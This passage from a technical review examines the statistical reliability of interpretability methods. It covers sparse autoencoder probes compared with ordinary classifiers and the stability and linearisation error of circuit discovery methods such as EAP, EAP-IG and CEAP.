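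In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and an MLP. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first choosing among the ordinary methods alone, then with the autoencoder probes added.

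With up to 1,024 labels and balanced classes, the autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. An extra candidate can't make the best available method worse, so the loss must have come from choosing the wrong method based on validation scores.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

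- With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement on average.
- The same was true when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- When up to half of the training labels were wrong, the autoencoder probes were no better than logistic regression on average. (Here they compared the two directly, because the validation labels were wrong too.)
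- On eight datasets with altered test text, such as a different language, logistic regression often generalised better.

The result with scarce labels suggests that tuned ordinary methods already control most of the estimation error that the autoencoder could have removed. When labels were plentiful, autoencoder probes did better with more features, so approximation error probably limited those with fewer features. Fitting both kinds of probe twice on about 20 examples would show whether the autoencoder lowers variance but adds an equal amount of bias.

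On the altered text, the cause was partly the choice of features. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of three datasets, keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, which suggests that the other seven reflected shortcuts in the training text. The third dataset seemed to need all eight.

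*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, a label that is linear in the concepts can be nonlinear in the hidden state. For example, suppose three concepts point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and at most two are present at once. The six possible nonempty combinations form a hexagon, with "no concepts" at its centre. No straight line can separate the centre from all six corners, so no linear probe can correctly classify whether at least one concept is present, however many examples it is trained on.

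*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder can perform well even when refitting it does not reproduce its features. As with probes, a researcher who wants to interpret the features should therefore compare them across refits, as well as comparing the scores.

### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery looks for the small set of connections, or edges, that a model uses for a task. The exact method, activation patching, replaces the value on one edge with its value from a contrasting prompt and measures how the output changes, which takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Researchers then average each edge's estimated effect over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

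In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuit found by EAP-IG depends on the sample. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three language tasks and ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

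The circuit also depended on the method's settings. On one task, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and replaced values gave a circuit whose Jaccard index with the typical one was only 0.09. Using more prompts wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it came from the settings.

#### Variance and linearisation error

Méloux and colleagues also computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which they interpret as extra noise from the approximation. However, EAP generally had both a lower standard deviation and a lower mean than the exact method. For example, an edge with an exact mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might have an EAP mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The ratio of standard deviation to mean would rise from 0.5 to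 1.2, even though the scores vary less. Part of the higher ratio therefore comes from EAP systematically underestimating the scores.

Variation between prompts also averages out. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. Edges with scores close to the cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit, which may explain much of the instability.

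The linearisation error doesn't average out in the same way. Let $M(a)$ be the model's score as a function of one internal value $a$, and let patching change this value by $\delta$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\underbrace{\nabla M\cdot\delta}_{\text{gradient estimate}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta}_{\text{curvature}}+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If $M(a)=a^2$, the gradient estimate is too low by $\delta^2$ on every prompt, so averaging more prompts can't remove the error.

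*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this error by comparing attribution patching with exact patching on the same prompts, so differences between samples can't explain the error. It also tested a correction that computes the curvature term, either once or at five steps along the change. The table gives the average error on the five components, such as attention heads, with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "recipient" task, the model must name the person who receives an object.

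| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia, the change was so large that a single correction overshot. Averaging the gradient over ten steps, which is close to what EAP-IG does, reduced the error on GPT-2 to 3.3%. EAP-IG therefore probably has less linearisation error than plain EAP, at least on tasks like this one.

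In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) confirmed that the errors often recur with the same sign. They measured some components exactly on a few prompts and added each component's average error to its estimate on new prompts. The correction cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual questions. But it raised the error by 52% on the recipient task with Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had measured the components with the largest estimated effects on each prompt, whose errors were unrepresentative.

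A researcher can separate sampling variance from linearisation error by running EAP-IG on two separate sets of prompts and patching a random selection of edges exactly. The difference between the two runs shows the sampling variance, and the gap between their average and the exact effects on the same prompts shows the linearisation error. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is a reasonable test of variance, but a circuit with a large linearisation error could pass it, because the same error recurs in every sample. *CIRCUS* (2026) keeps only the edges that remain after pruning under many different settings. The result depends less on one arbitrary cutoff, but all the settings use the same estimated scores, so they share any error in them.

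#### Different prompts, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better approximation can also reduce variance. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: }\ (a^K-a^0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad \text{CEAP: }\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

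Suppose the value stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 5, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 3, while CEAP gives it 1, its actual contribution. CEAP's circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

Wu and colleagues also found a source of variation that neither method can remove. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small used two groups of circuits for differently worded prompts, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues had reported a Jaccard index of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, but the two results may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, and averaging over a similar mix of wordings could hide the difference.

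If the model uses a separate circuit for each kind of wording, the error comes from trying to estimate a single circuit averaged over both, which may describe neither. More prompts in the same proportions would only estimate that average more precisely.
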